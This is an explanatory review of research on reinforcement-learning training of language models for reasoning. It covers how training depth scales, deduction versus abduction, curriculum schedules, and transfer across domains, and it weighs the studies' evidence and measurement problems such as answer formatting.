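A model trained to one depth can solve problems only somewhat deeper than that. In ScaleLogic's richest logic, the accuracy of the models trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to chance at about three times their training depth. At depth 28, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 40%. If it guessed on every problem it couldn't solve, it solved only about a fifth of the problems. Wang and colleagues allowed answers in these tests to be four times as long as in training, to avoid cutting the reasoning short.

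Much larger models without this training also did worse as depth increased. Of the six tested, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched the small model at depth 28, although each depth had just 30 problems.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 dropped abruptly as problems got harder. The models had to find a route through a network, given a shuffled list of its links. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one has to search ahead to know which first move is right. Lookahead differs from depth, since a route of 100 links with no forks has a lookahead of 1. Accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of about 100 to 200. When the same networks were written as if-then rules and the models had to name the next step of a proof, accuracy fell at a lookahead of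 about 16 to 32.

R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits and tended to write less on the hardest problems, so they were not running out of tokens. In 15 of 20 failures where R1 wrongly reported no route, it had overlooked a link in the list. When a route had no forks and its links appeared in order, every model was almost perfect. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the next link in a long, shuffled list. ScaleLogic also shuffles its rules, so its depth effect may partly reflect the same problem.

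A model's accuracy can drop sharply with depth because small errors compound, even if the model hasn't hit a hard limit. A model that follows each link correctly 99% of the time will complete 37% of 100-link routes but only 5% of 300-link routes. Training that cut the error rate to 0.1% would raise the second figure to 74%. ScaleLogic's smooth law can therefore be consistent with these sudden failures, because it describes how much training it takes to increase the depth at which a model's accuracy drops.

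Newer models still have this problem. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark based on real-world networks, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 79% of yes-or-no questions about whether a path connected one point to another, and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 73%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87% to 64% as the size of the connected part of the network grew from 100 to 250. Both models were set to low reasoning effort, and size is not the same as lookahead, so these results aren't directly comparable with R1's.

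### Gains outside the logic problems

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on eight outside benchmarks, six in mathematics and two mainly in science. Training on the richest logic to depth 14 raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 49.39% to 60.05%. Its score rose most on the 2024 AIME, from 21.7% to 43.8%, and least on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, from 40.2% to 43.7%.

Training on the simplest logic, if-then rules, never raised the average above 52.0%, even at depth 96. After about 100 training steps in each logic, the average had risen 2.3 points with if-then rules and 6.3 with the full set. This comparison is not quite fair because the richer problems also used more computation per step, but the simple logic's early plateau suggests that more training on it would not have closed the gap.

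Two checks make it more likely that the gains came from learning to solve the problems. When the researchers gave rewards at random, the average on the outside benchmarks fell slightly, to 48.1%. When they instead trained the model to imitate correct proofs, it answered 97.3% of new logic problems correctly, but its benchmark average fell to 24.1%. Both checks used the richest logic at depth 8, where ordinary RLVR reached a benchmark average of 55.7%.

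Some of the gain may come from the model learning to write longer and more careful reasoning in general, which Qwen3-4B doesn't do before training when its thinking mode is off. On one MATH-500 problem, the original model stopped after the obvious case and was wrong in all 8 attempts, while the trained model looked for other cases and was right 7 times.

### Can the law predict much longer problems?

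Wang and colleagues claim the power law only for the range of depths they tested. That range is narrow, ending at depth 14 in the richest logic, and most of the runs used a single random seed.

The choice of curve mainly affects predictions outside the measured range. Starting from 414 steps at depth 14, the power law predicts about 2,500 steps at depth 28, while an exponential fitted to the same runs predicts about 36,000. The exponential fits worse, so the lower figure is the better guess, but other curves could match the power law up to depth 14 and then diverge from it.

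The exponent also depends on which depths are included. For the logic with "and", it is 1.47 over depths 6 to 14 and 1.67 over the full range. Doubling the depth from 6 to 12 multiplied the number of training steps by 2.7, from 9 to 24, and doubling it again multiplied the number by 4, to 95. For the logic with "or", the exponent falls from 2.28 to 2.11 over the full range. These shifts may not mean much, because runs this short are noisy and the first 10 steps used a reduced learning rate. But they are large enough to matter in a long extrapolation. At ten times the depth, exponents of 1.47 and 1.67 give about 30 and 47 times as many steps.

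A related experiment shows that extrapolating from a power law can give poor predictions. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to name the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning, and increased the lookahead in stages. They fitted curves to the first 70% of the stages and used them to predict the rest. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the power law was typically off by 16 steps of lookahead, while a curve that levels off was off by less than one. The levelling curve had a ceiling of 82 steps. Training ended at 75, and the last five stages used 42% of the computation. For Qwen3-0.6B, the levelling curve also predicted better, but by a much smaller margin, and its ceiling was 324.

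A ceiling is more plausible in Huang and colleagues' experiment than in ScaleLogic. Their models had to do all their searching in a single pass through the network, while a model trained with RLVR can write more steps when a proof is deeper. Huang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Their result therefore doesn't predict whether or where ScaleLogic's curve would level off.

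Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that training kept extending the depth a small model could handle, without an explosive increase in the training required over the range they tested. They also suggest that failures on long problems are not fundamental to how language models are built and could be overcome with better training, but this goes further than their results. In the richest logic, no model learned a procedure that works at any depth, since accuracy fell to chance at three times the training depth. Going much deeper would also mean changing the set-up, because answers were limited to 8,192 tokens during training and already averaged 5,600 at depth 8.

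## Do distractors and the form of inference matter as much as depth?

ScaleLogic varied the depth of its problems but added only a few distracting rules, and all its problems were deductive. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied depth and distractors separately and trained a small model on four forms of inference. Training on distractors alone helped the model about as much as training on depth alone, and training on both helped more. The form of inference made a bigger difference. The model learned deduction far better than abduction, although part of that gap may come from how the researchers graded the answers.

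### One story, four kinds of question

In a simplified version of the stories they used, Ana owns a red ball and lends it to Ben, who returns it. Ana then gives it to Cleo. Ana is Ben's sister, and Ben is Cleo's father.

- **Deduction** (working out what follows): Who owns the ball while Ben has it? Ana does, because lending something doesn't change who owns it.
- **Abduction** (finding an explanation): Without the sentence "Ben returns it", Ana gives away a ball that Ben is still holding. The missing event is that Ben returned it.
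- **Induction** (inferring a rule): Suppose the story adds that Ana is Cleo's aunt. In another family, Dina is Emil's sister, Emil is Faye's father, and Dina is Faye's aunt. The rule is that a father's sister is an aunt, and the model must apply it to a third family.
- **Analogy** (carrying a relation over from one case to another): Ana is to Cleo as Dina is to whom? The answer is Faye.

Abduction is usually more open-ended than in the ball story, where the rules about owning and holding things leave few explanations to choose from. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides it into thinking of possible explanations and choosing the best one. For example, if a browser shows an error, the Wi-Fi or the website may be down.

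Researchers also use the same labels for very different tasks. In *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025), the deduction task is to satisfy a set of logical formulas, and the abduction task is to search backwards through a network of rules. A result about "abduction" in one study may therefore not apply to the task with that name in another.

### Depth and environment complexity

A program writes the stories and keeps track of who owns each object, who is holding it and whether it is broken. Depth (D) is the number of events that affect the object in the question, and ranges from 1 to 10. The ball story has a depth of 3, not counting the opening statement that Ana owns the ball.

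Environment complexity (T) runs from 1 to 6 and controls how much else is going on.

| T | Objects with their own events | People | Overlap in people between objects | Rate of swaps between objects' owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5–8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 8–12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 10–15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 12–18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 15–22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 18–25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

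At the highest level, the story mixes sentences about the ball with sentences about four other objects, and the same people handle several of these objects. Because all four settings rise together, we can't tell from the experiment which one makes a story hard. One level of T also isn't equivalent to one level of D, so we can only compare the two loosely.

### The training recipes

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They pre-trained it on 3.2 million stories, all with a depth of 1 to 4 and a complexity of 1 or 2. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy on each of 15 data recipes. Each recipe drew 220,000 questions from a different part of the grid of 60 depth–complexity combinations: 140,000 deductive, 60,000 abductive, 10,000 inductive and 10,000 analogical.

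The model had to give an answer and write out its working, called a trace. For a deductive question, the trace lists the object's owner, holder and condition after every event. The reward was 1 if the answer and the whole trace were correct, 0.2 if the answer was correct but the trace had any error, such as a skipped event, and 0 if the answer was wrong.

When the researchers rewarded only the answer, the abduction score fell below the pre-trained model's. The drop may reflect how the test was scored more than how well the model does abduction, because the test also required a complete trace, which the reward no longer encouraged.

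### Training on depth, distractors or both

The table compares four recipes. Each score is the percentage of questions across the whole grid for which a single attempt had both the right answer and the right trace.

| Recipe | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity only (D 1–4, T 1–6) | 45.3 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| Depth only (D 1–10, T 1–2) | 45.2 | 20.2 | 77.0 | 83.5 | 50.3 |
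| Both of these regions | 55.9 | 23.5 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 57.5 |
| Everything outside the pre-training region | 56.3 | 17.7 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 58.5 |

Combining the two regions raised the deduction score by more than 10 points, even though the combined recipe contained no stories that were both deeper than 4 and more complex than 2. On the questions all three models attempted, the combined recipe scored 5.5 points higher overall than complexity alone and 7.2 points higher than depth alone. Both differences were larger than the choice of test questions could explain.

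The combined recipe's overall lead comes from deduction, which makes up about two-thirds of the test. There was no clear difference on abduction, and the combined recipe scored slightly lower on induction and analogy. Its training covered 36 of the 60 combinations in the test, compared with 24 for complexity alone and 20 for depth alone, so some of its advantage may come simply from this wider coverage.

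Zhu and colleagues conclude that deduction benefits more from training on depth than from training on distractors. Their comparison of whole families of recipes supports this, but the deduction scores of the two broadest single-axis recipes differ by only 0.1 points. Recipes limited to the hardest part of an axis generally did worse than recipes limited to the middle, probably because the model rarely solved the hardest problems and so earned few rewards.

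ScaleLogic offers a rough comparison, because its wrong candidate conclusions also give the model more to search through. In the richest logic at depth 8, Wang and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 2 to 4, and the average score on outside benchmarks rose from 52.5% to 55.7%. Going from 4 to 6 added only 0.6 points, while greater depth kept improving scores throughout the range they tested. A few wrong candidates may be enough to teach a model to check each one.

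### Abduction outside the trained region

To test how well the training generalized, Zhu and colleagues measured the change in pass@128 on combinations of depth and complexity that a recipe had left out. For deduction, induction and analogy, the gains on these combinations were about 50% to 70% as large as on the ones the recipe had covered. But for abduction, performance on the left-out combinations got worse on average.

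The fall was statistically clear for six of the ten recipes tested, and none showed a clear improvement. Five of those six falls were small, between 0.7 and 4.8 points, and the average fall over all ten recipes, weighted by the number of combinations, was about 2 points. Only a third of the individual results were below the pre-trained model's.

The sixth fall, of 17.9 points, was for the recipe that covered everything outside the pre-training region. It left out the easiest combinations, which the model had already practised in pre-training. This looks like forgetting an old skill rather than failing to extend a new one to harder stories. Including some easy abduction questions might prevent it.

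The researchers think abduction carries over poorly because it requires working backwards. Their abductive traces start from the last event and check, one event at a time, whether the state before each event matches the state after the preceding event. Language models are known to have trouble with reversals. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to conclude "B is A".

But the ball puzzle can also be solved forwards, by reading until Ana gives away something she isn't holding. The required trace forces the model to work backwards, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of abduction from the difficulty of writing the trace in this form.

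The unequal mix of questions may also contribute to abduction's lower scores, since it had fewer than half as many questions as deduction. Increasing its share improved abduction, sometimes at the expense of the other forms. But the number of questions can't fully explain the gap, because induction and analogy had only 10,000 each and scored much higher. Their questions are about family relations and don't get longer as the object's history does. At depth 10, the best recipes solved only about 35% of deductive questions and 5% of abductive ones, even with 128 attempts.

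Recipes that helped deduction also tended to help abduction, with a correlation of 0.40 between the gains, and gains on induction and analogy were similarly correlated. These pairings may reflect shared subject matter rather than related forms of reasoning, because deduction and abduction both used the object events, and induction and analogy both used the family relations. Every recipe also included all four forms, so these correlations don't show that training on one form improves another.

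### Why more attempts stopped helping with analogies

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10% of analogies on the first attempt and 65% within 128 attempts. Training with almost any of the recipes raised both figures to about 85%.

Zhu and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that the model almost always gives the same response to a given question. This is a large improvement for someone who needs a single answer, but it is a problem for further training, because the model now gets the remaining 15% wrong every time and GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce. The collapse isn't inevitable, as the model trained only on the deepest and most complex stories still improved from about 55% to 85% with more attempts.

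The researchers say the other three forms gained about equally in pass@1 and pass@128. The deduction results fit that claim, but the induction results are less clear. On induction, the pre-trained model nearly caught up with the trained ones when given enough attempts, so much of the gain was also in getting the answer right the first time.

Induction scores also need careful interpretation because the answer can appear in the question. In the published example, the supporting sentences contain the word "great-aunt", which a model could copy. The trace check makes copying less useful here, but such shortcuts can be a serious problem when only the answer is graded.

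### Larger models

The abduction gap remained when the researchers repeated the whole process with models of other sizes, using the recipe that combined the depth and complexity regions.

| Parameters | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 46.6 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| 107 million | 55.9 | 23.5 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 524 million | 62.4 | 31.9 | 82.4 | 95.5 |
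| 1.02 billion | 65.5 | 33.5 | 87.6 | 96.2 |

Abduction improved by a larger proportion than deduction, but the gap between them grew from 26 to 32 points. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The statistical tests account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs, which could matter a lot. Switching to another model design of about the same size changed scores by up to 7.3 points, about as much as the differences between some recipes. Setting the number of rollouts per question to 8 sharply lowered one recipe's deduction score. Differences of a few points between recipes could therefore disappear in a second run.

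### Do existing models have the same weakness?

Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 existing models, giving each one three solved examples that matched the question's form, depth and complexity. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 82.7% on deduction and 26.5% on abduction. Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 had nearly identical gaps, and all 18 models did better on deduction than on abduction.

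The marking rules may account for part of this gap. A model that reads forwards and correctly names the missing event still fails if it doesn't write the expected backward trace. The required trace is also longer for abduction. For an object with 10 events, a deductive trace lists 11 states and an abductive one about 20. A model that gets each state right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the deductive trace 80% of the time and the abductive one 67%. This 13-point gap is much smaller than GPT-5.4's gap of 56 points.

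The rankings within model families also suggest trouble with the format:

| Model | Deduction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.9 | 18.3 |

Some models probably scored low because they didn't reproduce the trace exactly, even though they understood the story. A 72-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be worse at keeping track of a ball than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The small model trained on these stories also beat GPT-5.4 on analogies, by 82.3% to 61.7%, probably more because it had practiced the format than because it reasons better.

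The stories can be confusing. In the published example, one person is a man's son and also somebody's mother. The small model learned family relations only from stories like this, but a model that has learned the usual meanings of "son" and "mother" might treat the description as a mistake.

Some abductive questions may also have more than one reasonable answer. A gift and a sale change an object's owner and holder in the same way, so if the story leaves out a gift, a sale may explain the later events just as well. The verifier accepts different descriptions of the same event, so the effect on scores depends on whether it counts a sale as equivalent to a gift.

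Format is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the researchers' own models had practised the abductive format on tens of thousands of questions and were still much worse at abduction. Marking the existing models' final answers separately from their traces would show how much of their gap is real. The researchers describe their test as diagnostic, not as a fair ranking.

### Other evidence on abduction

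Other studies conflict on whether abduction is unusually hard. *Wiring the 'Why'* cites a survey that found it the easiest of the three main forms of reasoning for language models, and an assessment that found models struggle with it despite being good at deduction.

Some evidence suggests that abduction is hard to learn. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on deduction, induction or abduction. On True Detective, a set of mystery stories that depend heavily on abduction, Qwen3-8B scored 44.5% after training on deduction and 38.6% after training on abduction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.2% and 21.5%, respectively.

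Reinforcement learning can improve abduction on new tasks, however. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks that involved either producing an explanation or choosing one. They then tested the models on 11 tasks that weren't in the training mixture. In one, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. (The penny fits better, since he was looking into the fountain.)

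Their reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct, what share of the evidence the reasoning addressed, and whether the reasoning moved from evidence to explanation. A language model judged the last two. All four models improved on all 11 tasks, by an average of 7.4 points. This was 2.7 points more than with a reward for correct answers alone, so ordinary RLVR produced most of the gain.

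Some of the 11 tasks were controls that don't involve abduction, and those improved too, so part of the gain may be general reasoning. But the results make it likely that RLVR can teach abduction that carries over to new problems. Salimi and colleagues started with models whose training text already included a great deal about fountains, pennies and murders, and trained them on several kinds of abduction. The 107-million-parameter model had only its stories as training text and was trained on a single kind of abduction.

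### Easy problems first, or everything at once?

ScaleLogic's models needed less training when they started with shallow problems, but Zhu and colleagues got better results by mixing all difficulties from the start than by training in stages. One staged run trained on complexity levels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. Uniform mixing beat it by 3.7 points, and beat a similar three-stage schedule for depth by 6.1 points. Using more, smaller stages made the results worse.

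Training on hard stories first and easy ones last did slightly better than the reverse order, but finished behind uniform mixing by 2.0 points on complexity and 4.3 on depth. Runs that ended with hard stories did best on hard stories, and likewise for easy ones. The models seem to have retained what they trained on last and forgotten some of the rest.

The appendices of the two papers show that they tested quite different kinds of curriculum.

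| | Zhu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier levels | Drop out when the next stage starts | Stay in the mix in equal shares |
| Moving on | At set points in the budget | When recent accuracy reaches 70% |
| Length of training | Same budget for every schedule | Measured as steps needed to reach 90% accuracy |
| Starting model | 107 million parameters, trained only on these stories | Qwen3-4B, a general model |
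| Better schedule | Uniform mixing | Curriculum |

The ScaleLogic curriculum amounts to uniform mixing over a growing range of depths. When the maximum depth rises from 8 to 12, training still includes problems of depths 1 to 8, so the model has much less opportunity to forget how to solve them.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that other studies found benefits from curricula because they didn't fix the training budget. This doesn't explain ScaleLogic's result. If both runs stopped when the curriculum run reached 90%, they would have used the same number of steps and the uniform run would still be below 90%. (Equal steps might not mean equal computation.)

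A curriculum also worked better than a uniform mix of word lengths in an experiment by Stojanovski and colleagues that gave both schedules one pass through the data. The curriculum started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever performance passed 70%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned faster with the curriculum and finished with better results, even on the longest words.

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* that training in strict stages causes forgetting, and that too much practice on trivial problems can teach a model to give short answers without real reasoning. So they phase easy problems out gradually. With four difficulty levels, one of their schedules starts with 50% of problems from the easiest level, 33% and 17% from the next two, and none from the hardest. The shares are equal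 halfway through training and reversed at the end.

Another option is to replace questions the model has mastered with harder ones. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method, with about 13,000 questions per pass, did better than random sampling with 100,000.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is therefore that the staged runs dropped whole levels on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model had mastered them. Zhu and colleagues tried adding 20% of earlier questions back into each stage, which mainly helped on easier stories. ScaleLogic's approach would keep a much larger share. With three equal stages, two-thirds of the questions in the last stage would come from the first two. Running that schedule on the ball stories, with the same budget as uniform mixing, would test this explanation directly.

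## Does training on one kind of task improve others?

Training on one kind of task often improves others, but unevenly. Reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task tends to raise a model's scores in mathematics and simple programming, while scores on logic puzzles rise far more when the model is trained on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement comes from learning to give answers in the form the verifier expects, and in several experiments this effect is large enough to be misleading.

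### Train on one domain, test on all

Researchers measure transfer, the effect that training on one kind of task has on another, by training several copies of a model, each on a different domain, and testing every copy on all the domains. They judge each copy's gain on a domain against that of the copy trained on it, which shows how large a gain was possible.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Their logic problems were all about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and their puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained during training. Gains in the domain a copy was trained on are in bold.

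| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science | Trained on logic | Trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | **25.7** | 20.8 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 9.0 | **27.3** | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| Logic | 9.0 | 3.6 | **76.6** | 12.8 |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | **26.7** |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did. Mathematics training, however, produced only 12% of the gain in logic that logic training did.

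Cheng and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with more domains and larger models. They took 3,000 problems from each of Guru's six domains and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on one domain at a time. The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) or tables unless they trained on problems from that same domain, although the 32B model also improved modestly at tables after training on other domains.

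Transfer was weaker on harder tests. Training on other kinds of task easily improved scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval (164 programming problems). It improved scores much less on the AIME and LiveCodeBench (harder programming problems), and hardly improved them on puzzles about inferring a rule from coloured grids.

Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement on other tasks. Training on ScaleLogic's synthetic logic problems raised mathematics scores while the model's answers grew much longer, but in Cheng and colleagues' runs, training on programming, logic or table problems shortened the answers to problems of the same kind.

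### Harder problems and transfer

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether harder mathematics problems transfer better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, either on all their mathematics problems or on the harder ones that passed Guru's difficulty filter.

| Test | All problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 |
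| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHierTT (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on the harder problems raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on the two easier tests in other domains. On HumanEval, accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps. Scores on the harder tests outside mathematics changed little or improved. For a general model, Cheng and colleagues suggest using a wider range of difficulty or adding problems from other domains.

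### Games, mathematics and code

Some of the largest reported transfer comes from Reasoning Gym. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of generated problems at a time. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithms instead raised algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Scores improved in 13 of the 16 combinations of training and test categories they report, and none fell by more than 2.3 points. Their table leaves out training on the tested category itself, so it doesn't show how these gains compare with those from direct training.

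The algebra result is odd because the model had barely learned to play the games. Its reward levelled off early, and in a separate experiment, practising some games raised accuracy on a different one only from 0% to 3.3%. The improvement in algebra therefore probably didn't come from skill at the games.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) studied mathematics, programming and puzzles using the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruct version, which Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. The table shows scores before and after training on 10,000 mathematics problems.

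| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars and truth-tellers | 17.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 |
| HumanEval | 70.1 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 64.8 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 53.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often harms programming. The averages support this, but results on individual tests are less consistent. The instruct model got slightly worse at zebra puzzles, and the base model got better at HumanEval, a programming test. Training on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, was much more harmful and lowered the base model's HumanEval score to 23.8%.

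Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers also improved performance in mathematics, raising MATH-500 scores from 56.4% to 68.4% for the base model and from 69.0% to 73.2% for the instruct model. Training on programming lowered the base model's score to 50.8% but raised the instruct model's to 72.0%.

Mathematics training doesn't always harm programming. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and its programming scores rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. The harm in Li and colleagues' runs may depend on the model, the problems or how they asked the questions.

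### Better reasoning or better formatting?

A model can solve a problem and still score zero because the verifier can't find its answer. Training in any domain may fix this by teaching the model to finish its answer and put it in the right place. Training can also cause the problem if the model learns to use one answer format everywhere, even when a task requires another.

Li and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by testing the same trained models with different templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. A base model trained on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers solved 30.7% of zebra puzzles with the template from its training and 0.6% with Qwen's standard one. The instruct model's MATH-500 score fell from 73.2% to 1.8%, though changing the template can't have removed what the model knew about mathematics. On MBPP, the base model scored from 3.0% to 64.4% depending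 on the template, a much larger difference than the drops they attribute to mathematics training.

Formatting probably also explains much of the base model's improvement on zebra puzzles. Training on programming raised its score from 0.3% to 31.2%, almost exactly what the instruct model scored without extra training.

The science scores in *When Domains Interact* have a similar problem. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, but the untrained model scored 8% to 11%. It must often have failed to give a readable answer. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is no evidence that the model got better at science.

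Even the mathematics gains in that experiment look too large. Yang, Wang and colleagues recorded scores of 36% to 42% on MATH-500 at the start of training and 66.3% after training on mathematics. But Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same base model without this training. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the model learning to cope with that test set-up.

Yin and colleagues provide a better estimate because they separated wrong reasoning from correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. Mathematics training raised the MATH-500 score by 8.2 points, of which 7.0 came from fewer reasoning errors (down from 26.6% to 19.6%) and 1.2 from fewer formatting errors. A copy of the model trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model instead of a verifier, gained 7.6 points, of which 6.6 came from better reasoning. Transfer to mathematics therefore seems real, but on this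 model it added about 7 points rather than 20.

To guard against the same problem, Cheng and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped rising, used the same system prompt throughout and repeated the experiment on the 32B model, which follows instructions better. Each model therefore probably mastered the answer format it practised, but a model that has practised only boxed numbers may still be unable to write out a zebra puzzle's solution.

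Their comparison with other developers' models suggests that this happens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which trained mainly on mathematics, scored 0.5% on zebra puzzles, while the 32B model trained on all of Guru scored 45.2%. The test gives credit for partly correct solutions, and a random arrangement of 15 houses would place about 7% of the values correctly on average. The mathematics model therefore probably wasn't producing solutions that the grading program could read.

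In Reasoning Gym, models earned 0.2 for correct formatting on top of 1.0 for a correct answer, so a model that kept losing at games could still learn to format its answers. That may account for much of the surprising gain in algebra. This explanation is less convincing for the gains from training on algorithms, because both runs rewarded formatting, yet geometry rose by 22.3 points after training on algorithms and by only 6.0 after training on games.

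### The order of training

Developers who want a model to do well in several domains can train on them one after another or mix them together. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that the order can matter a great deal. These scores come from a separate evaluation, so they differ from those recorded during training.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The tested domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
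| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on mathematics before science did no harm and may have helped slightly with science. Training on mathematics after science lowered the science score by 12.9 points. The large drop was specific to mathematics, since training on logic or puzzles after science lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

At 25.4%, the model did no better than guessing. All the science problems were multiple-choice, and mathematics practice may have made the model less likely to choose an option. But that wouldn't explain why starting with science also left the model 5 points worse at mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues say they haven't separated the possible causes, and they tested only Qwen3-4B-Base.

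Training order made a bigger difference with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70.0%, while the reverse order gave 56.3%. Mixing all three from the start gave the highest average, 71.9%, and raised logic to 95.4%, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. But mathematics scored lower in the mix (80.4%) than with the best order (84.0%).

Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mixed set of 18,000 problems generally matched or beat training on a single domain, although the mixed set had six times as many problems. Nvidia mixed its tasks for Nemotron 3 Super too.

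Training on a mix of tasks can still make a model worse at a task the mix leaves out. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on mathematics and puzzles together, its average on programming fell from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding programming problems raised that to about 74% and gave the best overall average of any combination, 56.6%. However, the model then averaged only 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone.

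### Do updates from different domains conflict?

Another way to study transfer is to compare the updates themselves. Each batch of problems produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If g₁ is the gradient for mathematics and g₂ the gradient for tables, a small update on mathematics with step size η has roughly this effect:

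change in the loss on tables ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so training on mathematics should also help with tables. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, tracked these similarities during training on six domains, mostly using Guru's problems. To save computation, they used gradients from only the network's last four layers and compressed each one to 4,096 numbers. Mathematics and programming had negative similarity with nearly every other domain, and the most negative with each other. Tables had positive similarity with simulation, science and logic.

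Mathematics and programming work against the other domains at most weakly. No cosine similarity between gradients was much above 0.15 or much below −0.15. At −0.15, two gradients are about 99 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no relation and 180 direct opposition. If the gradients are equally long, an update on one domain would undo at most about 15% of the progress from an equal update on the other.

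The measured scores also show less conflict than the gradients suggest. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained separate models, each on 1,000 problems from one domain. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and training on mathematics still raised them by 5.0. The formula describes one small step, whereas a full run takes many steps and can also teach general habits such as finishing an answer properly.

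Even so, these small similarities were useful for choosing what to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues built a scheduler that favours domains where the model is learning and whose updates are similar to those of other domains. Averaged over three training runs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 33.9% with this scheduler, 31.8% with domains chosen at random, and 32.1% with a scheduler that ignored similarity between domains. For Llama 3.2 3B, the scores were 31.3%, 29.2% and 28.5%, respectively. The first scheduler spent less training on mathematics and programming than random choice, yet average scores in those domains did not fall.

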